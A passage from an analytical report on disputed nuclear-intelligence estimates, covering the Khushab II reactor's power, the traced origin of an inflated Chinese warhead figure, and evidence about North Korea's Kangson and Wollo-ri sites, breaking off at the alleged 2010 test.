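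Critics looked for physical limits, because proof that a site exists doesn't correct an overstated estimate of a real programme. A reactor can't keep producing more heat than its cooling system removes, and a country can't build more warheads than its plutonium and uranium allow.

### A reactor's power from the width of a ring

Albright and Brannan had inferred the new reactor's power, more than 1,000 megawatts, from a five-metre metal ring that they took for the reactor vessel. The step from power to plutonium is simple, because a reactor of this type makes roughly 0.9 grams of weapon-grade plutonium per megawatt of heat per day:

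yearly plutonium (grams) = power (megawatts) × days at full power × 0.9

At 1,000 megawatts and 220 days a year, this gives 198 kilograms, so the Institute's calculation of 40 to 50 weapons a year from that power is sound. But the result is proportional to the power, so if an analyst overestimates the power by a factor of ten, the weapons estimate will be too high by the same factor.

Albright and Brannan's own report suggested that two shortages might explain the slow pace of construction, but both were also reasons to suspect a smaller reactor. A 1,000-megawatt reactor could require 100 to 150 tonnes of heavy water, which slows the neutrons in the core, and the plant at Khushab made only about 13 tonnes a year. Filling the reactor from that plant alone would have taken eight to twelve years. Pakistan might also have lacked the capacity to extract the plutonium from so much used fuel.

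Within two weeks, a US State Department spokesman said the reactor would be "over 10 times less capable" than the Institute had estimated. Thomas Cochran, who directed the nuclear programme of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, also thought the estimate was too high and explained why.

### Vessel or shield

Builders surround a reactor vessel with shielding against heat and radiation, and often with a reflector that sends escaping neutrons back into the core. As Cochran argued in *What is the Size of Khushab II?* (2006), the ring was probably iron shielding with room inside for a much smaller vessel. He agreed with Albright and Brannan that the size of the vessel is a better guide to a reactor's power than the size of the building, but he disagreed that the vessel was visible.

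To show how much difference this makes, Cochran collected the dimensions of other heavy-water reactors, including CIRUS and DHRUVA in India. CIRUS followed the design of NRX, an early Canadian research reactor, and produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear test in 1974. The Institute preferred to compare Khushab with the American production reactors at Savannah River.

| Reactor | Power (megawatts of heat) | Width of vessel | Width of surrounding structure |
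|---|---|---|---|
| NRX | 42 | 2.7 m | 5.3 m (inside of concrete shield) |
| CIRUS | 40 | 2.8 m | 4.7 to 5.4 m (iron shielding rings) |
| DHRUVA | 100 | 3.7 m | about 6 m (reactor vault) |
| Savannah River | about 300 at first, later over 2,000 | 5 m | – |

A five-metre ring could therefore be either the vessel of a Savannah River reactor or the shielding of a reactor like CIRUS. The width alone was not enough to tell which, and the two readings led to estimates that differed by a factor of about 25.

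The two sides then argued about how people build reactors. Albright and Brannan (2006) replied in *Further Discussion of the New, Large Khushab Reactor* that builders put up the vessel first and then add the shielding around it. Satellite images had shown metal rings piled outside the building, and workers then lifted the rings in with a crane and welded them together. Albright and Brannan also said that the metal in a concrete shield would be wire and reinforcing bars, while the ring looked more substantial.

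Cochran answered that he had found no heavy-water reactor whose builders assembled the vessel on site before constructing the vault. The NRX vessel rests on steel plates and beams tied into a concrete structure, so workers must have poured at least the base of the shield before installing the vessel. India made DHRUVA's vessel in a workshop and must have lowered it into its vault. Canada's supplier shipped finished vessels for reactors of more than 2,000 megawatts to the Qinshan power station in China. If the Khushab crew welded the rings together inside the building, as Albright and Brannan believed, that method suits shielding better than a vessel. A shield can also contain solid metal. The one at CIRUS has two iron rings, each about 15 centimetres thick.

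Some of Cochran's other arguments were weaker. He said the ring looked too thick and dark for a vessel, which is usually made of thin aluminium or stainless steel. But the image had a resolution of 0.7 metres, so even 30 centimetres of iron would have been narrower than one pixel. He also noted that the Khushab building covered about as much ground as DHRUVA's and less than half as much as a Savannah River reactor's, although he had already agreed that building size is a poor guide to power. He measured one Savannah River reactor hall, the room that holds the vessel, at only about 19 metres across. That is much smaller than DHRUVA's hall, yet the American reactors eventually reached more than twenty times DHRUVA's power.

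The Savannah River comparison does not support the Institute's figure either. Those reactors had vessels about as wide as the Khushab ring, but they started at about 300 megawatts. By the formula above, that power would yield 59 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for 12 to 15 weapons. To reach 40 to 50 weapons a year, Pakistan would have had to more than triple the power, as the Americans later did. Albright and Brannan expected Pakistan to try, because heavy water is expensive and a larger output makes better use of it. They acknowledged that Pakistan might run the reactor below its maximum, but argued that "the capability remains and could be developed over time".

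### Cooling as a measure of power

Cochran also proposed a test based on the second reactor's cooling system, but nobody could carry it out yet because Pakistan had not built that system as of September 2006. A reactor that makes plutonium for weapons and no electricity has to get rid of practically all its heat. Khushab I, the first reactor, released that heat through a row of cooling towers, in which fans blow air past warm water. The Institute for Science and International Security had considered the size of those towers in its *Analysis of IKONOS Imagery of the Plutonium Production Reactor at Khushab, Pakistan* (2000).

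According to Russian engineering data from the late 1950s, each square metre of a cooling tower of this type can remove at most 0.093 to 0.116 megawatts of heat. The towers at the first reactor measured 58 by 10 metres, or 580 square metres, so they could remove at most 54 to 67 megawatts. That is a little more than the reactor's estimated power of 40 to 50 megawatts, which is expected because hot summers there make cooling harder.

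Cochran predicted that a 50 to 100 megawatt reactor would need 8 to 16 cells, the separate units of a cooling tower, each covering about 70 square metres. By the same data, a 1,000 megawatt reactor would need 120 to 150 cells, covering 8,600 to 10,800 square metres. For a reactor that large, Pakistan would more probably have used a different technology, such as the 30-metre-wide towers at a power station in Washington State. Satellite images would show an obvious difference between either of these cooling systems and that of a 50 to 100 megawatt reactor.

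This was a better test than measuring the ring again because Cochran said in advance what each outcome would mean, and anyone could buy the images and check. It also didn't depend on the order in which engineers assemble a reactor. Pakistan could have hidden the vessel under a roof, and a roof did cover the outer part of the building by April 2006, but cooling towers have to stand in the open air. Data centres face a similar constraint because their chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat.

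The cooling towers at the second Khushab reactor turned out to be small. *Steam Emitted From Second Khushab Reactor Cooling Towers* (Brannan, 2010) identified what looked like steam in an image from 31 December 2009, which suggested that the reactor had begun to operate. That year the International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent expert group that estimates world stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium, judged that the towers resembled those of the first reactor and that the two reactors were probably of comparable power.

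Tamara Patton, whose models of centrifuge halls later helped to refute the Lavizan-3 claim, made a more careful estimate from the towers. *Combining Satellite Imagery and 3D Drawing Tools for Nonproliferation Analysis* (Patton, 2012) analysed them in three dimensions to check whether their horizontal area was a usable measure of cooling capacity. She concluded that it was, and that each of the three reactors then complete had a power of 40 to 90 megawatts. Cochran had reached almost the same range, 40 to 100 megawatts, mostly from the ring and the designs of other reactors.

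Patton treated cooling capacity as an upper bound on a reactor's power, because a reactor can run well below what its cooling towers allow. Operators can also add towers later, so the bound applies only to the date of the satellite image. The method can therefore confidently rule out 1,000 megawatts, but it cannot reliably distinguish 50 from 100.

Some disagreement remains within that lower range. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Pakistan begins operating third Khushab plutonium production reactor* (2014) gives 40 to 50 megawatts for each of the first three reactors. The Institute came to believe, based on the extra cooling towers, that the newer ones had about twice the power of the first. Mansoor Ahmed, a specialist on Pakistan's nuclear programme at Quaid-e-Azam University in Islamabad, called this inference "speculative at best" in Defense News' *Fourth Pakistani Reactor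 Meets Long Term Goal* (2015). He noted that Pakistan could also raise the power by using slightly enriched fuel, which satellites would not show. That is a fair objection to an exact figure, but it does not support the 2006 estimate, because heat from enriched fuel needs as much cooling as any other heat.

### The Institute's revision

The Institute at first stood by its view. In *ISIS Update on Khushab Reactor* (October 2006), Albright and Brannan still believed that the reactor was "capable of far more powerful operation" than Cochran thought. They considered the question unsettled and asked the American and Pakistani governments to support their claims about the reactor's size with evidence.

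The revision came nine years later, in the middle of a long inventory of Pakistan's nuclear material. Albright (2015), in *Pakistan's Inventory of Weapon-Grade Uranium and Weapon-Grade Plutonium Dedicated to Nuclear Weapons*, wrote that the power "is not as great as originally predicted". Partly on the evidence of the cooling towers, he now estimated 80 to 120 megawatts for each of the second and third reactors. Applying the original assumption of 220 days a year to each estimate gives:

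| Estimate for the second reactor | Power (megawatts) | Plutonium per year | Weapons per year, at 4 to 5 kg each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute, 2006 | 1,000 | 198 kg | 40 to 50 |
| Cochran, 2006 | 40 to 100 | 8 to 20 kg | 2 to 5 |
| The Institute, 2015 | 80 to 120 | 16 to 24 kg | 3 to 6 |

Albright later estimated that all the Khushab reactors together had produced about 205 kilograms of plutonium from 1998 to the end of 2014. In 2006 the Institute had wrongly expected the second reactor alone to produce about that much in a single year. Albright and Kelleher-Vergantini (2016), in *Khushab Reactors Operational While New Construction Progresses*, estimated that Pakistan was adding "several" plutonium weapons a year.

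Albright described the 2006 figure as a judgement of the reactor's "ultimate capability", not of the power Pakistan would achieve, especially in its first years. This is consistent with the original report's wording, "capable of operating", but the headline figure of 40 to 50 weapons a year required the reactor to run at full power. Albright withdrew the large number but continued to call the ring a vessel, so he did not accept Cochran's explanation of what had gone wrong. The Institute was more direct about a newer construction site at Khushab, which it had once feared might be a fifth reactor. *Khushab Update* (Burkhard, Lach and Pabian, 2017) identified the site as probably a coal-fired power plant.

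Even by the lower estimates, the expansion was serious. Cochran expected the second reactor to double or triple Pakistan's production of weapons plutonium. He added that Pakistan could stretch its supply by surrounding a small plutonium core with highly enriched uranium, as American designers had done in the 1940s. A weapon might then need only two to three kilograms of plutonium, and a 100-megawatt reactor could produce enough for 7 to 10 weapons a year. The Institute had found a real and important project, but readers who remembered only the headline would have badly misjudged its scale.

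### China's tunnels and the 3,000 warheads

Karber's estimate for China went wrong in a different way, because it was not based on any measurement. He had been a strategist for senior American defence officials during the Cold War. According to Vice, he and a small group of students spent three years mapping the tunnels of China's missile force, which the Chinese call the "Underground Great Wall", by translating hundreds of documents and searching satellite images. Karber presented the results at a seminar in Washington in September 2011. One of his slides put China's arsenal at 2,350 warheads, and the Georgetown study raised the possibility of 3,000.

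Gregory Kulacki (2011) points out in *More on the Chinese Warhead Issue* that most of this work concerned the tunnels. He managed the East Asia project of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaign group. He criticised only Karber's warhead figures, which were 10 to 15 times higher than most estimates. Lewis, who was much ruder about the study, also accepted that "China has lots of tunnels".

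Karber asked why China would need thousands of miles of tunnels for only 300 or so warheads. Acton (2011), in *The "Underground Great Wall"*, answered with an American example. In 1979 President Jimmy Carter approved a plan to build 4,600 silos for 200 missiles and move the missiles among them. The Soviet Union wouldn't have known which silos were full, so it would have had to attack them all. The plan, which President Ronald Reagan later cancelled, shows that a government can want far more hiding places than weapons, so the tunnels didn't necessarily imply a large arsenal.

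Zhang (2012) reached a similar conclusion in *The Defensive Nature of China's "Underground Great Wall"*. A country with a few hundred warheads has good reason to fear that a first strike could destroy them all, and tunnels are one way to protect them. Long tunnels make sense for both small and large arsenals, so Karber could infer very little from their discovery about the size of China's arsenal.

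The Georgetown study also misread at least one site. It described a valley near Kunming, in southern China, as an underground base for the DF-31, a long-range missile that travels on a large truck. Kristensen (2011), in *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons*, placed an image of the truck over the satellite picture and found that the roads and tunnel entrances were too narrow for it. He thought the valley looked more like a munitions depot. The study's source for the claim appeared to be a post on a Chinese internet forum.

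Kristensen mainly objected that China didn't have enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium. He calculated that 3,000 modern thermonuclear warheads would need 9 to 12 tonnes of plutonium, or 3 to 4 kilograms each, and 45 to 75 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Independent experts estimated that China had about 1.8 tonnes of weapons plutonium left after its nuclear tests, and about 16 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The plutonium would run out first, after 450 to 600 warheads. He estimated that China had about 240 warheads, because nuclear states keep some material in reserve and China had fewer than 180 missiles and aircraft to carry the weapons.

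Lewis made the same calculation with 4 to 8 kilograms of plutonium per warhead and got a probable maximum of 375 warheads, with 700 as an extreme upper limit. China could have reached 3,000 warheads only with a secret source that had produced four to six times its entire estimated stock of plutonium, and Karber had presented no evidence of one.

### Tracing the number

If the warhead figure didn't come from the tunnels, it may have come from several Chinese web posts that Karber's slide listed as "Chinese statements on nuclear weapons". Kulacki read the posts and found that the bloggers had seen the numbers online and were asking whether they were true.

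He then went to Hong Kong to find what the bloggers had been reading, and to a university library in California for an older article that one of them had mentioned. Kulacki (2011), in *The Sources of Karber's Sources*, and Lewis, in Arms Control Wonk's *Collected Thoughts on Phil Karber* (2011), reconstructed the probable history of the figure:

1. In October 1986 Bradley Hahn, an American naval officer, wrote in the British journal *Navy International* that China had produced about 1,230 warheads.
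2. On 1 September 1995 *Zhengming*, a Hong Kong magazine hostile to the Chinese government, gave a total of 1,245 for the year 1985.
3. Two weeks later its sister magazine, *The Trend*, published the figure of 2,350 in an article by someone who used the pseudonym "Counter Left".
4. A mathematics professor summarised that article on Usenet, an early system of internet discussion groups. An anonymous user added an invented list of Chinese nuclear plants, and the result circulated as an essay under the name of a student in Singapore.
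5. Chinese bloggers discussed the figure, and Karber cited the bloggers.

The link between the first two steps and the third is inferred, but the evidence for it is good. Hahn had divided China's arsenal into 44 per cent bombs, 34 per cent strategic missiles, 20 per cent tactical missiles and 2 per cent mines. *The Trend* gave 40, 34, 25 and 1 per cent. Both articles listed exactly 250 aircraft of one type. The count in *Zhengming* stops in 1985, which is odd for a 1995 article unless the author was working from a much older source.

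Even the total of 2,350 looks like an update of Hahn's total of 1,230. *The Trend* also gave production rates of 110 to 120 and 140 to 150 warheads a year. Nine years at those rates would raise Hahn's total to between about 2,200 and 2,600.

Karber wrote in an email that the figure was originally reported to come from a leaked Chinese military document. Lewis says that *The Trend* never mentions such a document and that the mathematics professor introduced it by mistake, but Kulacki writes that the article does claim such a source. Either way, the overlap with Hahn's article makes it unlikely that the figure came from a leak.

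Hahn's figures would have been unreliable even at first hand. Kulacki says that much of the technical information in the 1986 article is now known to be wrong, and Lewis suspects that some of Hahn's Chinese contacts misled him. *The Trend* added its own errors, including a claim that China had six Xia-class ballistic missile submarines. Kulacki put a copy online with *The September 1995 Trend Magazine Article* (Kulacki, 2011) so that others could judge it.

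Karber changed his slides in December. Kulacki (2011), in *Prof. Karber Adjusts His Report on China's Nuclear Arsenal*, found that a new version replaced the total with yearly production rates, including one of 200 warheads a year that appeared in none of the listed sources. Karber had also removed from the list the only blog post that cited the 1986 article, so readers could no longer trace the number to its American origin. Another version that week restored the total of 2,350 and labelled it Chinese data from 1995, citing a different blog post whose first sentence named *The Trend*.

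### Karber's defence and the Russian general

In his defence, Karber told The Washington Post, "I don't have the slightest idea how many nuclear weapons China really has," and said the same was true of everyone else in arms control (quoted by Lewis). Kristensen also wrote that only the Chinese government knew the exact number. But estimates of China's plutonium gave a rough upper limit, and 3,000 weapons was far above it.

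In 2012 Karber cited apparently separate support from Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's strategic missile forces, who had published an estimate of 1,600 to 1,800 Chinese warheads. In Conservative Daily News' *The REAL size of China's nuclear arsenal* (2012), Karber argued that the Russian specialists were credible because of Moscow's past and current role in China's nuclear programme, and added that Russia's missile forces had good intelligence on the arsenal.

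This would have been strong evidence if Yesin's information had come from Russian intelligence. Lewis argued in Arms Control Wonk's *Yesin on China's Nukes* (2012) that it probably came from the same Usenet discussion. Yesin listed Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, as a source of bomb material, an error that also appears in the Usenet post. He described a site at Koko Nor as active, but China had closed it in the mid-1980s, and Lewis had visited it in 2005.

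The shared mistakes suggest copying but don't prove it, because American intelligence had made the Baotou error in the 1960s and Yesin might have taken it from there. Lewis's colleagues disagreed sharply about Yesin, and several considered him serious and objective. The Koko Nor error does show that his information was badly out of date, whatever its source.

The high figure appeared in a magazine, an online essay, several blogs, a Georgetown presentation and a Russian general's article. How much these repetitions add to the evidence depends on whether each person had separate knowledge. Suppose, as an invented example, that a report of a large arsenal is three times as likely when the arsenal is large as when it is not. Five independent reports would together have a likelihood ratio of 3 to the power of 5, or 243. If four of them copied the first, the ratio would still be 3.

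The same caution applies to the lower estimates. Kristensen reported in *STRATCOM Commander Rejects High Estimates for Chinese Nuclear Arsenal* that in August 2012 General Robert Kehler, the head of US Strategic Command, rejected the high figures and said China had "several hundred" warheads. Kristensen was pleased that this agreed with his estimate of 240, but he had based that estimate partly on statements by American intelligence agencies, so Kehler's agreement was not fully independent. The lower figures were more credible mainly because several researchers had separately reconstructed how much plutonium and enriched uranium China could have made.

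The false number spread in headlines. Kristensen collected several, including one about China "hiding up to 3,000 nuclear warheads in secret tunnels", and worried that people would remember the headlines and forget the details. By Acton's account, Lewis had traced the 2,350 figure to the student's essay as early as 2004, seven years before Karber used it. Lewis was most concerned that inflated claims about China would give Russia another reason to keep its thousands of short-range nuclear weapons.

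### China's later build-up

China's arsenal has grown a great deal since then. The US Defense Department's December 2025 report put the number of warheads in the low 600s as of 2024, and the silo fields that analysts found in 2021 leave room for more missiles. This later growth doesn't vindicate Karber, because his claim was about the warheads China might already have had in 2011, and even the recent figure is only about a fifth of 3,000.

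His method would not have detected the growth either. The number came from a 1986 article and assumed production rates, so it would have been the same if China had stopped building warheads. A forecast that comes closer to the truth over time deserves credit only if its author had evidence of the changes that brought it closer.

Kristensen's estimate for 2011 rested on much better evidence, but he also inferred from an American intelligence assessment that "no vast warhead expansion is in sight", and a vast expansion followed. His calculation of how many warheads China's plutonium would allow has held up better. He found that China already had enough for 450 to 600, so it could have built most of its present arsenal from its 2011 stock.

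## How are disputes settled in North Korea, where inspectors cannot go?

The IAEA has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009, so analysts who disagree about a suspected site there can't expect a visit to settle the matter. Krüger reached the engineer who built the Syrian cotton mill, but analysts are unlikely to reach the engineer who built a suspected site in North Korea.

Three disputes have had different outcomes. In 2018 researchers said Kangson, a walled complex outside Pyongyang, was a uranium enrichment plant. Others rejected the claim, but the IAEA now also calls Kangson an enrichment plant, probably in large part because of photographs that North Korea released. In 2020 some of the same researchers linked a site at Wollo-ri to nuclear warheads, but the site's purpose is still unknown. Scientists have disagreed about whether North Korea secretly tested a very small nuclear device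 in May 2010. A reanalysis of the seismic records pointed to an earthquake.

### The case for Kangson

In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American group a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex. The group included Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos National Laboratory. He and Robert Carlin, a former State Department analyst, write in 38 North's *A Closer Look at North Korea’s Enrichment Capabilities and What It Means* (2024) that the visitors concluded other centrifuge facilities had to exist, because North Korea must first have tested its machines in cascades, the linked groups in which centrifuges enrich uranium step by step. Analysts therefore had good reasons to expect a second plant before anyone pointed to Kangson, and the dispute was about whether the building there housed it.

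American press reports in mid-2018 revealed that US intelligence called a suspected plant "Kangson", an old name for the town of Chollima. Lewis and his team searched the area, ruled out other large buildings and settled on one complex. Ankit Panda, a journalist and nuclear analyst, published their finding that July in The Diplomat's *Revealing Kangson, North Korea’s First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site* (2018). The visible evidence was as follows:

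- The main hall measured about 50 by 110 metres, enough for slightly more enrichment than the expanded plant at Yongbyon.
- A wall one kilometre long enclosed the site, along with blocks of flats up to seven storeys high.
- The site had a monument or mural and what was probably an obelisk, but state media had never reported a visit by a leader.
- In eight winter images the roof of the hall was free of snow while nearby roofs were white.
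- Builders were at work on the hall by April 2002, about when North Korea is thought to have begun investing seriously in centrifuges.

Many heated factories would melt the snow on their roofs, and a missile plant might have the same wall and flats. The most specific evidence came from a US government source, who confirmed to Panda that this was the complex American intelligence meant. But the source confirmed only the location, so to accept that the complex enriched uranium, readers had to trust an intelligence judgement whose basis they could not examine.

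In his article, Panda stated flatly that North Korea had been enriching uranium there for more than a decade. Lewis was more careful, telling The Diplomat that his team "can't say whether it is, or is not, an enrichment plant" but had found no obvious inconsistencies. Albright, whose work had led to the first press report of a secret plant with a similar name, was not convinced that this was the building.

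### The objections

38 North, a website on North Korea run by the Stimson Center in Washington, published two detailed objections. One, *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018), mainly concerned security. The complex stood 1.4 kilometres from a major highway, and its access road had no barrier or checkpoint. A missile factory two miles away had outer checkpoints and a reinforced gate, and guards at Yongbyon stopped visitors miles before they reached the enrichment halls. The article also argued that North Korea's specialised nuclear construction brigades would have left distinct signs in satellite images, and suggested that Kangson was probably an extension of the missile factory.

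This argument was based on the assumption that a secret plant would resemble known nuclear sites. But those sites may be known partly because they are unusually conspicuous. A government hiding a plant might well give it a factory gate instead of several rings of checkpoints.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director general of the IAEA, made a more technical case in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020). He accepted that the main building could hold 5,000 to 6,000 centrifuges and that its floor space was close to that of the plant Khan's network had designed for Libya. But he found that Kangson differed from known enrichment plants in several ways.

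The windows in an image from January 2003 suggested the building had more than one floor. Centrifuges normally stand on concrete pads weighing several hundred kilograms, which Heinonen considered too heavy for an upper storey. Engineers would also be reluctant to put centrifuges on the ground floor, because the heavy concrete above might fall on them in an earthquake. The central hall looked taller than the six metres this type of centrifuge needs. Heinonen also saw none of the air-conditioning units visible at Yongbyon and at Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta.

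He also looked for deliveries. If Kangson was running at full capacity, workers would have to move 40 to 60 large cylinders of uranium hexafluoride in or out every year. A UN panel had reported that the governments watching the site had not noticed any. This is better evidence than seeing none in a few commercial images, because governments can watch a site much more closely. But The Diplomat had described a large opening that seemed to let trucks drive into the hall, where workers could have unloaded the cylinders out of sight.

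Heinonen thought Kangson was more likely a workshop that made and tested centrifuge parts, which would explain why intelligence agencies connected it with enrichment and why it seemed to lack some of an enrichment plant's equipment. He wrote that only an on-site inspection could establish its function. European intelligence officials were also more cautious than American ones, according to a Korea specialist quoted in Business Recorder's *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*.

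The IAEA took a middle position for several years. As late as August 2024, its *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024) stated only that Kangson "shares infrastructure characteristics" with the enrichment plant at Yongbyon. The agency added that it could not confirm the purpose of any North Korean site without access. The report also described an annex that soon became important evidence. Builders had begun it beside Kangson's main building in February and completed its exterior by early April.

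### Photographs from inside a centrifuge hall

On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published five photographs of Kim Jong Un visiting a centrifuge plant. They were the first public pictures of the country's centrifuges, but the accompanying reports did not give the plant's location.

Analysts writing for the same website, 38 North, initially disagreed about where the enrichment plant in the pictures was. *First Look at North Korea’s Uranium Enrichment Capabilities* (2024) distinguished two rooms by their floors, walls and ceilings, and suggested that one of them might be at Yongbyon. Hecker compared the pictures with what he had seen at Yongbyon in 2010. The layout looked nearly identical, but the centrifuges and their piping were different, and he and Carlin judged that the plant was "almost certainly outside Yongbyon". They said it was still disputed whether the plant was at Kangson.

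Lewis tested the Kangson explanation by comparing the photographs with satellite images from two periods of construction, since satellites can see a building's internal walls and columns only before the roof goes on. According to Radio Free Asia's *Satellite photos show expansion of suspected North Korean uranium enrichment site* (2024), Lewis matched the main hall with images from 2002. The second room seemed to be the new annex, which a satellite photographed in February 2024, a month before it got a blue roof. He called the annex's odd shape and unusual columns and beams a "strong match", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Photos Likely Show Undeclared North Korea Uranium Enrichment Site, Analysts Say*. NK Pro, working with Lewis's institute, reached the same conclusion in *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024).

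The irregular arrangement of beams and columns was much stronger evidence than the wall or the monuments, because many North Korean sites have walls and monuments but few buildings are likely to share that arrangement. The photographs also showed centrifuges, so nobody had to infer the building's purpose from its exterior. If the match was right, both questions were settled.

Heinonen disagreed. He told Radio Free Asia that the images of the annex showed partitions suited to offices and storerooms, and repeated that it made no sense to put centrifuges below other floors. He suggested that Kim had visited a third plant, perhaps where North Korea had installed its first centrifuges from Pakistan in the 1990s. Kangson did not exist then, and IAEA inspectors were at Yongbyon.

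That objection has since weakened. In June 2026 Kim visited another new enrichment plant, and the IAEA matched photographs of the visit with satellite images of a two-storey building at Yongbyon. The agency concluded that the building had cascades on both floors, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. This does not prove that Kangson has the same arrangement, but North Korea evidently does not follow the rule that Heinonen drew from plants elsewhere.

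### Kangson in 2026

The IAEA changed how it described Kangson after the photographs appeared. In early 2025 its director general, Rafael Grossi, said they showed "an undeclared enrichment facility at the Kangson Complex", as quoted by The Korea Herald. By June he was comparing a new building at Yongbyon with "the Kangson enrichment plant", as quoted in *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (Lewis and Lair, 2025). In August 2026 the agency reported signs that Kangson's annex had begun to operate in January. In November Grossi again referred to the operation of enrichment facilities at both Kangson and Yongbyon, according to Arab News' *IAEA says North Korea is expanding uranium-enrichment plant at Yongbyon* (2026).

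The agency still hasn't been inside, so its statements are weaker than a confirmation by inspectors. They are also not fully independent of the earlier evidence, because the agency looked at the same photographs as everyone else. Still, the building's frame matches the pictures well, so it is now very likely that Kangson enriches uranium. If so, the 2018 claim was right about the building, even though much of the published evidence for it was weak, and anyone who accepted Heinonen's conclusion would have dismissed a real plant, even though his objections were detailed and testable.

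The photographs also narrowed estimates of North Korea's output. VERTIC, a research organisation that specialises in checking compliance with treaties, estimated in 2023 that the country could have made between 280 kilograms and 2.1 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by the end of that year. VERTIC's *Understanding North Korean Uranium Enrichment* (2025) gives a range of 1.8 to 2.6 tonnes by the end of 2025. The top of the earlier range was more than seven times the bottom, compared with less than one and a half times in the new one.

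But analysts still disagree about the number of centrifuges. 38 North counted about 70 in each visible row of the large room. With four rows to a section and six sections, it estimated:

70 × 4 × 6 = 1,680 centrifuges

One estimate put the total for both rooms at over 2,000 centrifuges. Lewis and Lair estimated 3,936 in Kangson's main hall and another 1,968 in the annex, enough together to make about 110 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year. That production estimate also assumes that each machine performs as well as North Korean engineers told Hecker's group in 2010. Photographs of the outside of a centrifuge can't show what its rotor is made of, and Hecker and Carlin warn that if the early centrifuges had aluminium rotors instead of strong steel ones, estimates based on the engineers' figure would be four times too high.

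### Wollo-ri

Lewis's group at the Middlebury Institute noticed that Kangson had housing inside its wall and monuments to unannounced visits, and began to look for the same combination elsewhere. It found both at Wollo-ri, a village near Pyongyang. The group had first noticed the site in 2015 but did not publicize it because it could not tell what the site was for. It disclosed the site in July 2020 because a forthcoming book by Panda reported that American intelligence associated a facility near Wollo-ri with nuclear warheads.

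Dill, Laboon and colleagues gave the group's reasons in *Wollo-ri Nuclear Facility* (2020). Two weeks later Jacob Bogle, an independent analyst who maps North Korea, replied in *Wollo-ri* (2020). He checked most of the features against known nuclear, military and civilian sites, as the table shows.

| Feature | Why it suggested a nuclear site | Comparison with other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | A wall surrounds the site | A nearby chicken farm has a wall twice as long. Wollo-ri has three entrances, while other known and suspected nuclear sites have one |
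| Housing | Blocks of flats stand inside the wall, as at Kangson | Neither of two uranium mills has housing, nor do the individual research and production areas at Yongbyon |
| Monuments | They seemed to mark visits that state media never reported | North Korea has at least 5,175 towers like the one at Wollo-ri, and neither of the site's monuments is of the type that marks a visit |
| Underground works | The site backs onto a hill and some buildings could hide entrances | No images show piles of excavated earth, and the main buildings are not flush with the hillside |
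| Traffic | Cars, trucks and containers suggested continuing production | Bogle did not test this feature separately |
| Bottling plant next door | It has little security, no housing and publicised visits by leaders | Most civilian sites have no wall, but some do, and so do many nuclear sites |

The monuments show how this kind of comparison can help. Bogle had surveyed monuments across North Korea in 2019, so he knew roughly how common each type was. The tower at Wollo-ri was a common type. The site's second monument, apparently a mural of two former leaders, was rarer, with fewer than 300 in the country, and suggested that the site was important. But monuments, a perimeter and housing don't show that a site makes warheads, since the air force headquarters has them too.

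Bogle also looked for a civilian place that combined these features, because features that are common separately might still be rare together. He found the Samchon Fish Farm, which has a security wall, housing, several monuments and a partly underground water system. This one example shows that the combination is not unique to nuclear sites, though not how often it occurs. The bottling plant was therefore a weak comparison. If an ordinary factory lacks a wall, an analyst can infer that the walled site next door is different, but not that it is nuclear.

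Some of Bogle's own arguments are less convincing. He thought that simple guard huts and three entrances were too little protection for warheads. Light security was also one of the main objections to Kangson, where it turned out to be a poor guide. He estimated that the flats could house about 450 workers and doubted that North Korea would need so many to make at most a dozen warheads a year, but he had no North Korean warhead plant for comparison. His case against warhead storage is stronger, because an American official had described a storage site without naming Wollo-ri, and the nearest known ballistic missile base is almost 70 kilometres away.

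In 2020 analysts also still disagreed about whether Kangson enriched uranium, so its features could not yet serve as reliable signatures of a nuclear site. Later evidence removes that difficulty, but Kangson is still only one example. Its flats and monuments might reflect the importance North Korea gives to many military projects, not just nuclear ones.

The public statements were also more confident than the written analysis. Dill and colleagues wrote that little in the images indicated the site's specific role, but Lewis told CNN that the factory was "still making nuclear weapons" (*New satellite imagery shows activity at suspected North Korean nuclear facility*). Analysts could infer from traffic that the site was busy, but not what the workers were making.

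The link to government intelligence was also weaker than at Kangson, where a government source had confirmed that Lewis's team had found the right building. At Wollo-ri, Panda had asked Lewis whether he knew of a site near a place with that name, and Lewis recognised one he was already watching. The CIA and the Pentagon declined to comment to CNN. American intelligence could have been right about a warhead facility in the area, and the Middlebury group could still have picked the wrong complex.

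South Korean military and intelligence authorities dismissed CNN's report, according to a broadcast that Bogle cites. Heinonen saw little possibility of a nuclear facility there, and a South Korean defence analyst suggested that the site had some other military purpose. NK News' *Wollo-ri* listed warhead storage, warhead manufacture and a military academy as competing possibilities. The academy explanation came from an alleged North Korean official, who said that the site trained political officers for anti-aircraft units, but Bogle rejected it because the site did not look like North Korea's other political and security schools.

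Outsiders still do not know what Wollo-ri produces, whether it has an underground section or whether it is the site in the intelligence assessment. The IAEA's August 2024 report covers Kangson but doesn't mention Wollo-ri. The omission is only weak evidence against the claim, because the report deals mostly with nuclear material, reactors and the test site, and might not cover a workshop that makes non-nuclear warhead parts. More images of the building exteriors are unlikely to settle the question, because the exteriors fit several possible purposes.

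### The alleged nuclear test of May 2010

In the dispute about May 2010, scientists had instrument measurements to work with. Between 13 and 23 May, monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected faint traces of radioactive xenon and of the substances it decays into. The air had passed over North Korea a few days earlier. Nuclear reactors and medical isotope plants also release xenon, so the gas alone did not prove an explosion.

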